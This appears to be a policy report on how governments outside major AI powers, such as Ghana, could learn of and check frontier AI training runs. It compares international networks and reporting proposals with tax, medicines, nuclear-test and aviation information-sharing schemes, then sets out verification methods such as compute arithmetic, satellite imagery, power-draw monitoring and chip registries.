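When members met in San Diego in December 2025, they agreed to shift their focus to how to test models well, including through joint tests. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, they also renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what they agree on, such as using repeatable methods and writing the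 main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. That last principle could help the Ghanaian official, but only if the members publish their findings.

Members do not appear to use the network to exchange confidential information about training runs. CADE describes exchanges of technical knowledge and policy experience, and UK AISI lists what evaluators should share as an open question. Institutes are unlikely to publicise a confidential exchange, so the lack of any public mention proves little by itself. Stronger evidence is that UK AISI, which coordinates the network, does not receive information about how companies train the top models, so it has little of this kind to pass on. Two members could still share information privately under a bilateral agreement.

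If the network did carry training reports, the company in the example would give its report to the American government's testing centre and could set conditions on its use. The centre would remove whatever it considered sensitive and send the rest to the other members. Either the company or the centre could refuse to share the report. Nobody has settled who would be liable for a leak, but a company that blamed Kenya's representative would probably complain to the American centre, because it had trusted the centre with the report. Kenya couldn't forward the report to Ghana, because a ban on passing it on is one of the first conditions the company would ask for.

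In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed a way to admit more countries to the network without giving all of them everything. They wrote the paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, just before the San Francisco meeting. The network then had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and they described it as more of a gathering than an organisation.

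| Tier | Who would belong | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent body | Votes, leadership of working groups and all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose governments have begun some work on AI safety | Places in working groups and some shared resources, but no vote |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Places in particular projects and some resources |

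Ghana could probably join as an observer, or as an associate if its government had begun work on AI safety. It would get more than it does now, but a confidential training report would almost certainly be reserved for core members, who would need strong cybersecurity. Adan and colleagues would let the members decide what each tier receives, so they could give observers a one-page warning. The proposal also puts companies in the observer tier, so anything the network sent to all observers might reach the developer's rivals.

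Adan and colleagues also suggest a central clearing house with secure channels, like those that financial intelligence units use with help from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. They add that several countries could share a regional institute, since it may be wasteful for each to create its own.

### International reports on training

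An international body could collect reports from many companies, write digests for every member, and notice things that no single government would see. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance research group at Oxford, called for an international reporting regime, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). The regime would cover compute providers as well as developers, partly to catch companies that split a training run across borders to avoid scrutiny.

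The invented run uses 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company secretly divided it equally among providers in four countries, each would see less than the 10^26 threshold:

3.1 × 10^26 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25

The company would still have to count the whole run under a law like California's, but no provider would see anything above the threshold, and neither would a regulator who spoke to only one provider. A body with all four reports could add them up, but it would have to work out that the four customers were one company, which might have rented the chips through subsidiaries. Splitting the run would also slow it down, which makes the tactic less attractive.

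Customers of compute providers would worry about confidentiality, so Trager wants providers to report only metadata where possible. This could include who rented the chips, how many and for how long, but not the customer's code or data. He also points out that providers already have ways to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Governments might need exceptions for national security, and these could leave the largest gap in the digest, since a home government could come to see every frontier run as a security matter.

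The digest for Ghana might show that one customer used more than 10^26 FLOP at four sites between March and May. It could reveal a run that the company had tried to hide, which the other routes are unlikely to do. But only the developer could tell the official that the model might find software flaws, because metadata from providers would not show this.

The body's staff would edit the digests. Governments could refuse to contribute unless a treaty obliged them to. If a staff member leaked information, the company might have to rely on the body to discipline them, because international organisations and their staff usually have some immunity from national courts.

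Proposals for a permanent organisation differ on what it should oversee. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) would extend standards, licensing and liability to the global level. Under their plan, an International AI Organisation would certify jurisdictions, much as existing bodies do in aviation and shipping. It could tell Ghana that American oversight met the agreed standard without having to mention a particular training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor individual companies and computing clusters, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear facilities.

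Belfield's agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and governments kept to them, and help countries share in the benefits, including through training and computing infrastructure. It would grow in stages out of bodies that already exist. The AI safety institutes would first test new models, then set up secure ways to share information, such as the date a company planned to start training. Governments would agree on common safeguards at AI summits. Later, the agency would check companies' publications against those safeguards, try out remote monitoring and eventually audit data centres.

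Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, and progress since 2024 has been uneven. Institutes test new models, but their network has shifted its focus to the science of evaluation and has no visible system for sharing training dates. The US government has also dropped its rule requiring companies to report planned training runs, which would have been a natural source of those dates.

The proposed incentive could hurt a country like Ghana. Under a companion agreement, states could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. A state with no frontier developer would have to write and enforce rules for training runs that weren't happening there, or go without the chips. Help from the agency might make this manageable. By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA, so a body with similar membership would leave out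 few states.

### What the UN and China have set up

The United Nations has created two AI bodies that include every member state in some way, but neither collects reports on training runs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 researchers from different regions and published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups, first took place in Geneva later that month. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led a session in Geneva, explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that the Panel is meant to supply evidence and the Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers. She also wants to link the Panel with the network of institutes.

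An Atlantic Council commentary on the Dialogue argues that enough organisations already exist but that they lack ways to work together. It calls for common standards for reporting incidents and for regional networks that would feed into international work. It does not mention a working system for sharing information among institutes, and a commentary written at the main UN meeting on the subject presumably would have if they had one.

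China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is even less developed as a source of information about training. Premier Li Qiang offered to share experience and products, which may be valuable to Ghana, but its cybersecurity agency would not learn from them when a Chinese company expected to finish training a model. It isn't clear that the organization has any way to get such information from Chinese developers, or that their government would let them provide it.

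In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a new international body with a narrower job, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters. The body would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking skills and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to become public eventually. The registry would record incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, not planned training runs. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems, so the signatories may struggle to get European support.

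### Speed, detail, goodwill and access

The times below are estimates, because there is no public record of a training report travelling by most of these routes.

| Route | Speed | Detail about a run | Dependence on goodwill | Access for a state outside every club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Immediate for readers, but often only at release | Little before release | High, unless a law requires it | Full |
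| Direct notice | Hours or days | Whatever the company agrees to send | Very high | Only if the company chooses that state |
| Two regulators | Days or weeks, after months or years of negotiation | Only what the first regulator holds and may share | The company's matters less, the regulator's more | None without an agreement |
| Network of institutes | Probably weeks | Apparently none at present | High for both the company and its home institute | None now, some under tiered membership |
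| International body | Probably months | Totals and trends, with few names | Low under a binding treaty, otherwise high | Good, if any state can join |

Every office that relays the information adds delay. Services Australia took five days to tell the Signals Directorate about OpenAI's email, even though both belong to the same government. If two offices each took that long, a warning that the invented company had halted its run would arrive ten days late. A ministry planning next year's budget could accept that delay, or even a digest three months old, but an official who has to repair a mail server before criminals attack it would need the warning sooner.

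A legal duty to report makes the company's goodwill less important, but it does not oblige the home government to tell anyone abroad. This matters most when the home government is on bad terms with the other country's government. A company with customers in Ghana might then have a better reason than its home government to warn Ghana, provided the home government didn't stop it.

For now, a state outside every club gets only what companies publish or choose to send it. A regional office could improve its position. The Atlantic Council commentary cites the Smart Africa AI Council as an example of regional cooperation, and a similar body could run one emergency number and one secure office for many countries. Companies could keep one African contact up to date more easily than 54, and the office could ask for a seat in the network. If the office forwarded the whole report to every member, though,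 a leak would be almost as likely as if the company had sent it to each of them directly. The office could avoid much of that risk by keeping the report and sending members only instructions, such as which software to patch and by what date.

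## What has one-way sharing achieved in other fields?

Ghana does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, but it takes part in two older systems that supply governments with information they could not gather alone. In 2025 it exchanged bank account records with other countries, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests helped a Ghanaian expert attend its technical meetings. Medicines regulators and aviation authorities also depend heavily on their counterparts abroad. All four fields have a record going back years, so they can be compared on what receiving governments had to promise, how many took part and what went wrong.

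### Records of foreign bank accounts

Someone who lives in Nairobi and keeps money in Zurich can easily leave it off a Kenyan tax return. Since 2017, a growing number of countries have addressed this by automatically exchanging information about bank accounts. Banks identify accounts held by residents of other countries and report them to the local tax authority, which sends the records once a year to the countries where the account holders live. The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) counts 116 jurisdictions that have begun these exchanges and 13 more that have promised to begin by 2028.

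According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), a country can receive records only after it passes a law that makes its own banks collect the same information for other countries, signs an international agreement, and builds a system to send and receive the files. Assessors examine how it protects confidential data before it receives any records, and again afterwards. If they find a serious problem, the country must fix it to receive records. It may use the records only for the purposes in the agreement. Curaçao sent records to 78 partners in 2024, then suspended its exchanges while it reviewed its safeguards.

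The rules also require each participating country to exchange records with every interested jurisdiction that meets the confidentiality standard, so Switzerland can't leave out a small country because dealing with it is inconvenient. Ghana, which joined voluntarily, sent records to 71 partners in 2025. The United States is the major exception. It exchanges records under its own law, and it acknowledges in its agreements that it still needs to match what its partners send. That is not encouraging for an AI scheme that would depend on the US government to pass information on.

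Developing countries receive far more through the exchange than they send. In 2024 they received data on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion and sent data on 21 million accounts worth €440 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026). But almost none of the poorest countries take part. Of the about 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income, only Rwanda and Uganda appear in the OECD's table, and both started in 2025, eight years after the first exchanges. The table lists only the data each country sent, but because the exchange is reciprocal, few other low-income countries are likely to be receiving any.

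Reciprocity is probably a large part of the reason. Before a poor country can learn what its own residents hold abroad, it has to write laws and connect its banks so that it can report the few accounts that foreigners hold there.

Many of the authorities that did receive the data were slow to use it. Tax Notes (2023) reported that 48% of exchanging countries used the records to notify taxpayers in 2023, and only 34% used them to collect tax. Both shares had risen since 2022. Zayda Manatta, who ran the secretariat that oversees the exchanges, attributed the rise mainly to officials' growing confidence. Saint Lucia first exchanged records in 2018, and two tax officials from India began helping it use them in December 2023. In 2025, its staff were still matching cases to existing audits by eye.

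It is hard to say how much money the records have brought in. Developing countries have identified €48 billion in extra revenue since 2009, out of €135 billion worldwide, according to RegFollower (2026), a tax news service summarising OECD figures. But automatic exchange began eight years after 2009, so a good part of the total must have come from other sources, such as answers to requests about particular taxpayers. "Identified" revenue may also include money that nobody has collected yet.

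### Tax reports from multinational companies

A multinational with a mine in a poor country may try to book the profit somewhere with low taxes. Country-by-country reports can reveal this. They list the group's revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets for each country where it operates, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025). If the group reports a very large profit on an island where it employs three people, an official who receives the report has good reason to ask why.

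The parent company files the report with its home tax authority, which sends it to other countries where the group does business. Receiving authorities must keep the report confidential and meet a condition called "appropriate use", which means they may use it to judge which companies deserve an audit but can't calculate a tax bill from it alone. This reassures companies that a rough summary will not be used as evidence against them. In the OECD's 2025 review of 142 jurisdictions, 107 had passed the confidentiality assessment without needing an improvement plan, and 89 had sufficient measures for appropriate use, according to Dancau's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025*.

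A country can meet both conditions and still receive very little. Boie, Wegener and Olbert explain in *Don't Fear the Sunlight* that a developing country sees a multinational's worldwide figures only if it has an exchange agreement with the multinational's home country. Some low-income countries were still outside the network in 2025. Five years earlier, the aid charity Oxfam said that low-income countries still had no access to the reports (Tax Notes, 2020). An undated count in the Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *Tapping into the potential of public country-by-country reporting for African countries* lists seven African countries that had activated the exchange: Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Senegal, Seychelles, South Africa and Tunisia. None is a low-income country. The Alliance campaigns for companies to publish the reports, so it has a motive to stress the gaps, but Boie and colleagues,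 who are academics, also describe large disparities.

The scheme puts countries without an agreement at a disadvantage. The Alliance points out that once a parent company's home country requires the report, other countries have only limited power to demand a copy from the local subsidiary. They mostly have to wait for the home country to send it. A treaty on AI training could easily do the same harm. If it said developers only had to report to their home government, countries such as Australia might lose the right to ask a developer directly, and might get nothing in return.

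### Tax inspectors on loan

The best-known scheme for helping tax authorities is Tax Inspectors Without Borders, which the OECD and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) have run since 2015. It sends experienced auditors to work beside local officials on real cases, usually for one or two years. OECD/UNDP's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders Annual Report* (2026) counts 165 programmes in 71 jurisdictions, which have helped collect an extra $2.72 billion, about four-fifths of it in Africa. The two organisations put the return at $125 for every dollar spent.

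These are the programme's own figures, and some of the money would surely have come in without it. They are also very weak evidence about shared data, because most of the programmes help with ordinary audits of multinationals. Only a handful have helped officials to use foreign account records, and the programmes on country-by-country reports run only in Nigeria and Peru. In Peru, experts from Mexico and Britain started work in December 2023, and officials began applying what they had learned to real audits in 2025. The African Tax Administration Forum's results need the same caution. ATAF (2026) reported $685.8 million collected in 2025 with its support, but *African Tax Forum Helped Raise $686M In 2025, Report Says* (Pinner, 2026) attributes that largely to action on value-added tax.

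The programme does show that officials can learn a difficult technical job from visitors. Egypt received its first auditors in 2017. In June 2025 it became a partner that can send its own staff to help others, and it is due to start in 2026, along with Colombia and Zambia. An Egyptian auditor may also be better at explaining the work to a Sudanese colleague than someone from a much better-funded ministry.

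However, the OECD/UNDP programme helps with account records only in countries that already exchange them reciprocally, so governments that lack the capacity to join the exchange can't get this help.

### Assessment reports for medicines regulators

Before a company can sell a medicine in a country, the national regulator normally has to approve it. Reviewing a medicine from scratch takes chemists, doctors and statisticians, who read a very long file on how the company makes the product and what happened in trials. The World Health Organization (WHO) does this review for certain medicines and vaccines, through a service called prequalification. Under its collaborative registration procedure, it gives national regulators the full assessment and inspection reports. A regulator can then do a much shorter review, for example by confirming that the product is the same one the WHO assessed.

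WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* describes this as reliance, in which one regulator bases its decision on another's assessment. The national regulator still decides and can refuse a product WHO has accepted.

The conditions are lighter than those for tax data. Regulators join voluntarily and agree to process the applications they receive (WHO, 2016). Only officials the regulator designates may see the reports. According to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, the regulator also commits to decide within 90 days of getting access, and to tell the WHO and the company within another 30. The WHO therefore learns whether its reports led to anything, while a country that shares bank account data may never find out whether its data did.

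Approval seems to be much faster as a result. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* gives a median of 90 days, compared with about two years by the normal route. If the median and the target count days in the same way, roughly half of the approvals took at least the full target time. The comparison probably overstates the procedure's effect, because companies and regulators choose which products to put through it and may choose the easy ones. But selection is unlikely to explain all of the 21-month difference.

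Uptake has been less impressive. In an early count, Access Accelerated found that 15 authorities in 14 countries had joined since the pilot began in 2012. More have joined since, but a reliable current total is hard to find. In 2015, a parallel route opened for medicines assessed by strict national regulators rather than the WHO. In its early years it led to 59 approvals of 16 medicines across 23 countries, an average of fewer than four approvals per medicine. Rethink Priorities also describes use of the WHO's procedure as limited and mostly confined to medicines.

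One problem is that companies have to take part as well as regulators. Researchers at Duke University recommended trying to recruit more of both and replacing some of the WHO's consultants with permanent staff, according to GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*. One central assessor can save dozens of small regulators from repeating the same work, but a staff shortage there will delay them all.

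### Seismic data for countries without seismologists

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The organisation preparing for the treaty, usually called the CTBTO, has nevertheless run its monitoring system provisionally from Vienna for years.

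The system monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, 293 of the planned 321 stations were certified, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They send their measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software and analysts pick out events from the background noise. The centre then sends the raw data and its analysis to the 187 states that have signed the treaty. It leaves each state to decide whether an event looks like a bomb, an earthquake or a quarry blast.

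A state receives the data through a national data centre, which also advises the government. The centre can be a university department or a geological survey, and several institutions can share the job. The state also needs a secure account, but it doesn't have to host a station or employ a seismologist. The CTBTO will help it set up the centre by providing computers, training and a software package called "NDC in a box", which staff use to receive and examine the data. In 2025 the CTBTO installed equipment in ten countries, including Yemen, Eswatini and Solomon Islands. About 560 people attended its 24 training events, some in French or Spanish, for data centres and stations.

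Since 2022 the CTBTO has concentrated on the signatories that were not using the system. Seventeen states have set up or revived a data centre, 13 have opened or reactivated secure accounts, and 19 have received equipment. Somalia and Latvia both got a centre in 2025. These are good results for countries that could never have built the network, but some states had evidently set up a centre or an account before and let it lapse.

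Nobody seems to have a good figure for how many states actually use the data. The CTBTO is trying to find out by examining what the new centres do with it and interviewing their staff. A centre in a country with no neighbours suspected of nuclear testing might go for years without finding anything about tests to report to its government. But the data also has everyday uses, such as research on whales and the climate. Twenty-two states have agreements to receive it for tsunami warnings, which gives them a reason to keep the equipment running.

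CTBTO (2023) put the network's total cost at about $2.9 billion, with four-fifths of it spent on verification. The network also depends on host countries to pay for maintaining their auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries have struggled to do. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped pay for repairs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on one another for decades. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new aircraft, and authorities elsewhere validate the certificate, which is much less work than repeating the whole assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's aircraft.

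Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, one from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and the other from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents involved a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the system's power over the aircraft among the safety issues it had reviewed.

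An international panel, which included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe, examined how the Boeing 737 MAX had won approval. *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* (AviationPros) reports the panel's finding that Boeing's technical description for the FAA lacked full details of when MCAS, the anti-stall system, switched on and how strongly it could push. MCAS was never evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents, according to the panel, quoted in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019). The FAA had also left too much of the work to Boeing, according to *Review Panel* (AVweb). It knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (AIN, 2019).

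A foreign authority that relied on the FAA's certificate inherited all of these gaps. It is less clear exactly what Boeing told each authority abroad, but the FAA could hardly have passed on what it did not know. A careful reader in Jakarta could not have found the problem by checking that the FAA had completed every step, because the paperwork could be in order even if the description of MCAS was incomplete.

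Reliance also makes a row of approvals look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose that one regulator has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If a second regulator examines the aircraft independently and is equally good, the chance that both miss it is 1%:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If the second regulator only accepts the first one's conclusion, the chance stays at 10%, no matter how many more do the same. Real regulators fall in between, because they check a few things for themselves and can make the same mistakes.

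Sending a warning after the first crash was not enough either. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to give crews a procedure for runaway trim, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The second aircraft crashed four months later. Other authorities took their own steps to return the 737 MAX to service rather than simply following the FAA's clearance, as Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* acknowledges. Europe's regulator also carried out its own design review.

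### Conditions that recur

All the schemes that worked made someone in the receiving government responsible for handling the information. Medicines regulators designate the people who may read a report, and treaty members designate a data centre. The OECD's *Tax Transparency in Africa 2024* (2024) tells tax authorities to set up an exchange unit with its own resources, delegated powers and a written procedure. This condition is the easiest to copy. An officer assigned to this job would probably have read OpenAI's email to Services Australia sooner.

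Confidentiality conditions were strictest where the sender shared the most information. A tax authority has to let assessors examine its safeguards before it receives millions of account records, while a medicines regulator that will receive a few reports mainly has to limit who reads them. A one-page notice about a training run seems closer to the medicines case, so requiring a full assessment of the recipient's safeguards first, as in the tax case, would be excessive.

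More countries gained access where senders had to share with every country that qualified, as in the exchange of account records. That exchange includes many middle-income countries that never had a deadline to join. Sharing of country-by-country reports depends much more on agreements between particular countries, and Africa has had a small share of those agreements. But even the exchange of account records has almost no low-income members, because members must also send data. One-way disclosure of AI training reports would drop that requirement, which is an advantage over the tax model.

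Recipients also did better when the information came with analysis. A regulator with the WHO's assessment can decide in about three months, while some tax authorities spent years working out what to do with raw account data. The 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on someone else's analysis. A receiving government should therefore get the reasons behind a conclusion and a list of what the assessor did not examine, and should be able to ask the assessor questions.

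Finally, officials lose skills they seldom use. Tax inspectors learn on cases they already have to finish, and tsunami warnings can give data centre staff work between suspected nuclear tests. Notices about frontier training runs might arrive only a few times a year. An office that handled only those notices could easily lapse, like the data centres that the CTBTO had to revive, so it would probably be safer to give the notices to a team that handles cyber warnings every day.

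### Where the comparison with AI training fails

| Field | What counts as acceptable | Evidence besides the word of the party concerned | How long the information is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account records | Tax law | Banks report on their customers | Years, while the authority can still collect the tax |
| Medicines | Detailed requirements for quality, safety and effectiveness | Inspections of factories | Years, if the product stays the same |
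| Nuclear tests | No explosions at all | About 300 monitoring stations | Days for a response, decades for research |
| Aircraft | Detailed certification requirements | Test flights and the accident record | Until the design changes |
| Frontier training runs | No agreed standard | Very little so far | Often weeks |

The medicines procedure works because a regulator in Accra knows which requirements the WHO applied and broadly shares them. No such agreement exists for AI. If a developer reports that its model will probably find unknown flaws in software, no international rule determines whether that is acceptable, or what safeguards would make it so. A receiving government could use the notice as a warning, but it could not treat a foreign regulator's silence as approval. Standards alone would not be enough. Aviation had many, but Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given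 to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel on the 737 MAX found the FAA's requirements had not kept up with increasingly complex aircraft.

Speed is a more practical difference. In 2025, countries exchanged account records for 2024, and the delay mattered little because unpaid tax from 2024 was still owed. The hypothetical training run lasts 90 days, so a ministry that took as long as a medicines regulator to decide would reach its decision on the day the run ended, even if it received the report on the first day. Developers can also change a model several times a year through post-training, whereas a medicine needs a new assessment if its formula changes.

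Secrecy is also harder to overcome in AI than in medicine or tax. A medicine's inventor often has a patent, so rivals who know the formula can't legally sell copies until it expires. AI developers protect many of their training methods mainly by keeping them secret. A bank record leaked by a tax official mostly harms one taxpayer, while a leaked forecast of a model's hacking skills could do harm in many countries. Home governments have security reasons for withholding such information, and those reasons seldom apply to a malaria drug.

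The nuclear comparison fails on the most important point, which is independent detection. An underground explosion sends seismic waves thousands of kilometres, and the country responsible cannot stop stations in other countries from recording them. A training run gives off heat and uses a great deal of electricity, but neither reveals what the model can do or whether its safeguards work. The nearest equivalent may be tax reporting, in which banks disclose information about customers who might prefer to stay hidden. Compute providers could report on developers in the same way, but their records would not show what a model had learned. A government that receives a training report has to rely mostly on the developer for that information.

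## How could a receiving government check what it is told?

A government that depends on a developer's word can still have it checked. A reviewer can test whether the figures in a training report agree with one another and with evidence from outside the company, and can look for training runs that the company left out. Finding omitted runs is the hardest part, because a truthful report on one run doesn't rule out unreported ones.

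*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, similarly distinguishes the computing that a developer declares from the computing it does not declare. It is about states checking on one another, including states determined to cheat. Such checks require engineers, inspectors or spies. A small ministry has none of these, so for most methods it would have to trust somebody who has them.

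### Do the figures fit together?

The invented run in the earlier specimen report used 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Suppose each chip is rated at 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that. The total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This agrees with the company's figure. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D allows another check. Suppose the company reports a "dense" model, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, with 10^12 parameters. It must then have trained the model on about 52 trillion tokens:

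3.1 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^13

The electricity should fit too, at about 324 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for a cluster that draws 150 MW.

Now suppose the company reports the same chips, dates and model, but only 15 trillion tokens and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Those two figures agree with each other, and the total is conveniently just below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. But at the same speed, the cluster would have finished in 26 days:

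9 × 10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.25 × 10^6 seconds

An official should ask what the cluster did for the other 64 days, though the answer may be innocent. The chips might have arrived in batches, or a crash might have forced the engineers to repeat a week's work. The company might also have used the cluster for small experiments, or to answer customers' questions with an older model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that the total for a rented cluster is only an upper limit on any single job, because the customer may run several. An honest company should be able to list the other jobs and when each ran.

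Small mismatches prove little, partly because a chip's rated speed depends on how it stores numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that an A100 is rated for twice as many operations per second in an eight-bit format as in a sixteen-bit one. Specialists' figures can also be imprecise. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of full speed, but an H100 is usually rated at about 10^15 operations per second, which would make the total nearer 1.6 × 10^26. A gap of that size doesn't justify accusing a company of anything, but a gap of more than threefold is worth asking the company about.

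Anyone with a spreadsheet could do these sums in an afternoon, but the version of the report for receiving governments leaves out several of the figures. The official in Ghana would need somebody with the full version to do the sums for her. A company that set out to deceive could also invent figures that agree with each other, so the check mainly catches mistakes and careless lies.

### Satellite images and electricity

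AI chips give off so much heat that a large data centre is hard to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The building for such a site can be as small as 2,000 square metres, but it typically has an array of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have even one. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

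The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, which tested a program that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. The invented cluster, at 150 MW, is far above that limit, but an image could confirm only that the building exists and has enough cooling.

A small office wouldn't need its own image analysts for this, because Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a catalogue of large AI data centres. But the listed sites hold only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so a cluster could easily exist without being in the catalogue.

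Electricity records belong to the utility, so a verifier needs its cooperation. If the cluster were in Ghana, the official could ask the power company whether the site had used 324 GWh. For a cluster in California, she would have to rely on the American authorities or the developer.

A company could be doing hidden computing even if its electricity bill matches the work it declares. Kimpson and colleagues tested A100 chips and found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A company could therefore declare work that would normally use a lot of energy, do it with less, and use the rest for undeclared computing. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work and measure the energy it uses.

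Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a site is doing. During training, the chips pause about once a second to exchange results, and the site's power draw dips each time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When nobody tried to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

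The same researchers tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step had any success against the program, which still caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. In small experiments, training a model this way took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

All this evidence comes from simulated power data, and other machines with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm. If the method works in a real data centre, it could help explain the missing 64 days by showing whether the cluster was training a model or serving customers. A host government could make such a meter a condition of the building permit, but it would probably need outside help to interpret the readings.

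### Chips and the companies that rent them out

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists. This makes new chips fairly easy to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. A government could use these figures to spot implausible claims, though they don't show where the chips are. For example, a developer that had never bought or rented more than 20,000 chips could hardly have trained a model on 100,000.

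An international registry would go further by recording where each chip is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs permission but no new technology, so it could begin immediately. The time future chips take to reply to servers in known places could also show roughly where they are, but a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. A small office could consult a registry but could not inspect data centres worldwide to keep one accurate.

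Compute providers' records come closest to showing what happened inside a cluster. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing and maintenance. Providers know the rental details, how much power the machines drew, and how much data passed between them. A large training run in 2024 would have kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The machines would have exchanged data in regular patterns but sent little to the internet.

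A provider can estimate the size of a job from the number of chips, their speed and the hours of use, or measure it more closely with counters on the chips. Because the provider doesn't look at the customer's code or data, its records can't show whether the customer trained on biological data or ran a safety test.

In research, programs that sort jobs from such records have distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a job or split it among providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, so that somebody who rents a very large cluster for a few days still attracts attention.

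The UN board's brief describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the computing provider would confirm the notice before letting the run start. This works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies. If Google trains a model in its own data centres, for example, the provider's records also come from the developer, so they are not an independent check.

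A small office could not analyse these records, and no provider would want to send them abroad. But the office could use a signed answer to a simple question, such as whether the company used more than 10^26 FLOP between March and May.

### Auditors and insiders

An auditor with access to a company's offices can read internal test results and compare them with the training report. The UN board's brief lists audits by people among the ways to verify frontier AI, and argues that companies' own reports cannot replace outside oversight. A government without specialists could understand an auditor's conclusions if the auditor wrote them plainly. But a yearly audit like the one Illinois will require would often come too late for a 90-day training run. A developer that hires its own auditor can also choose a lenient one.

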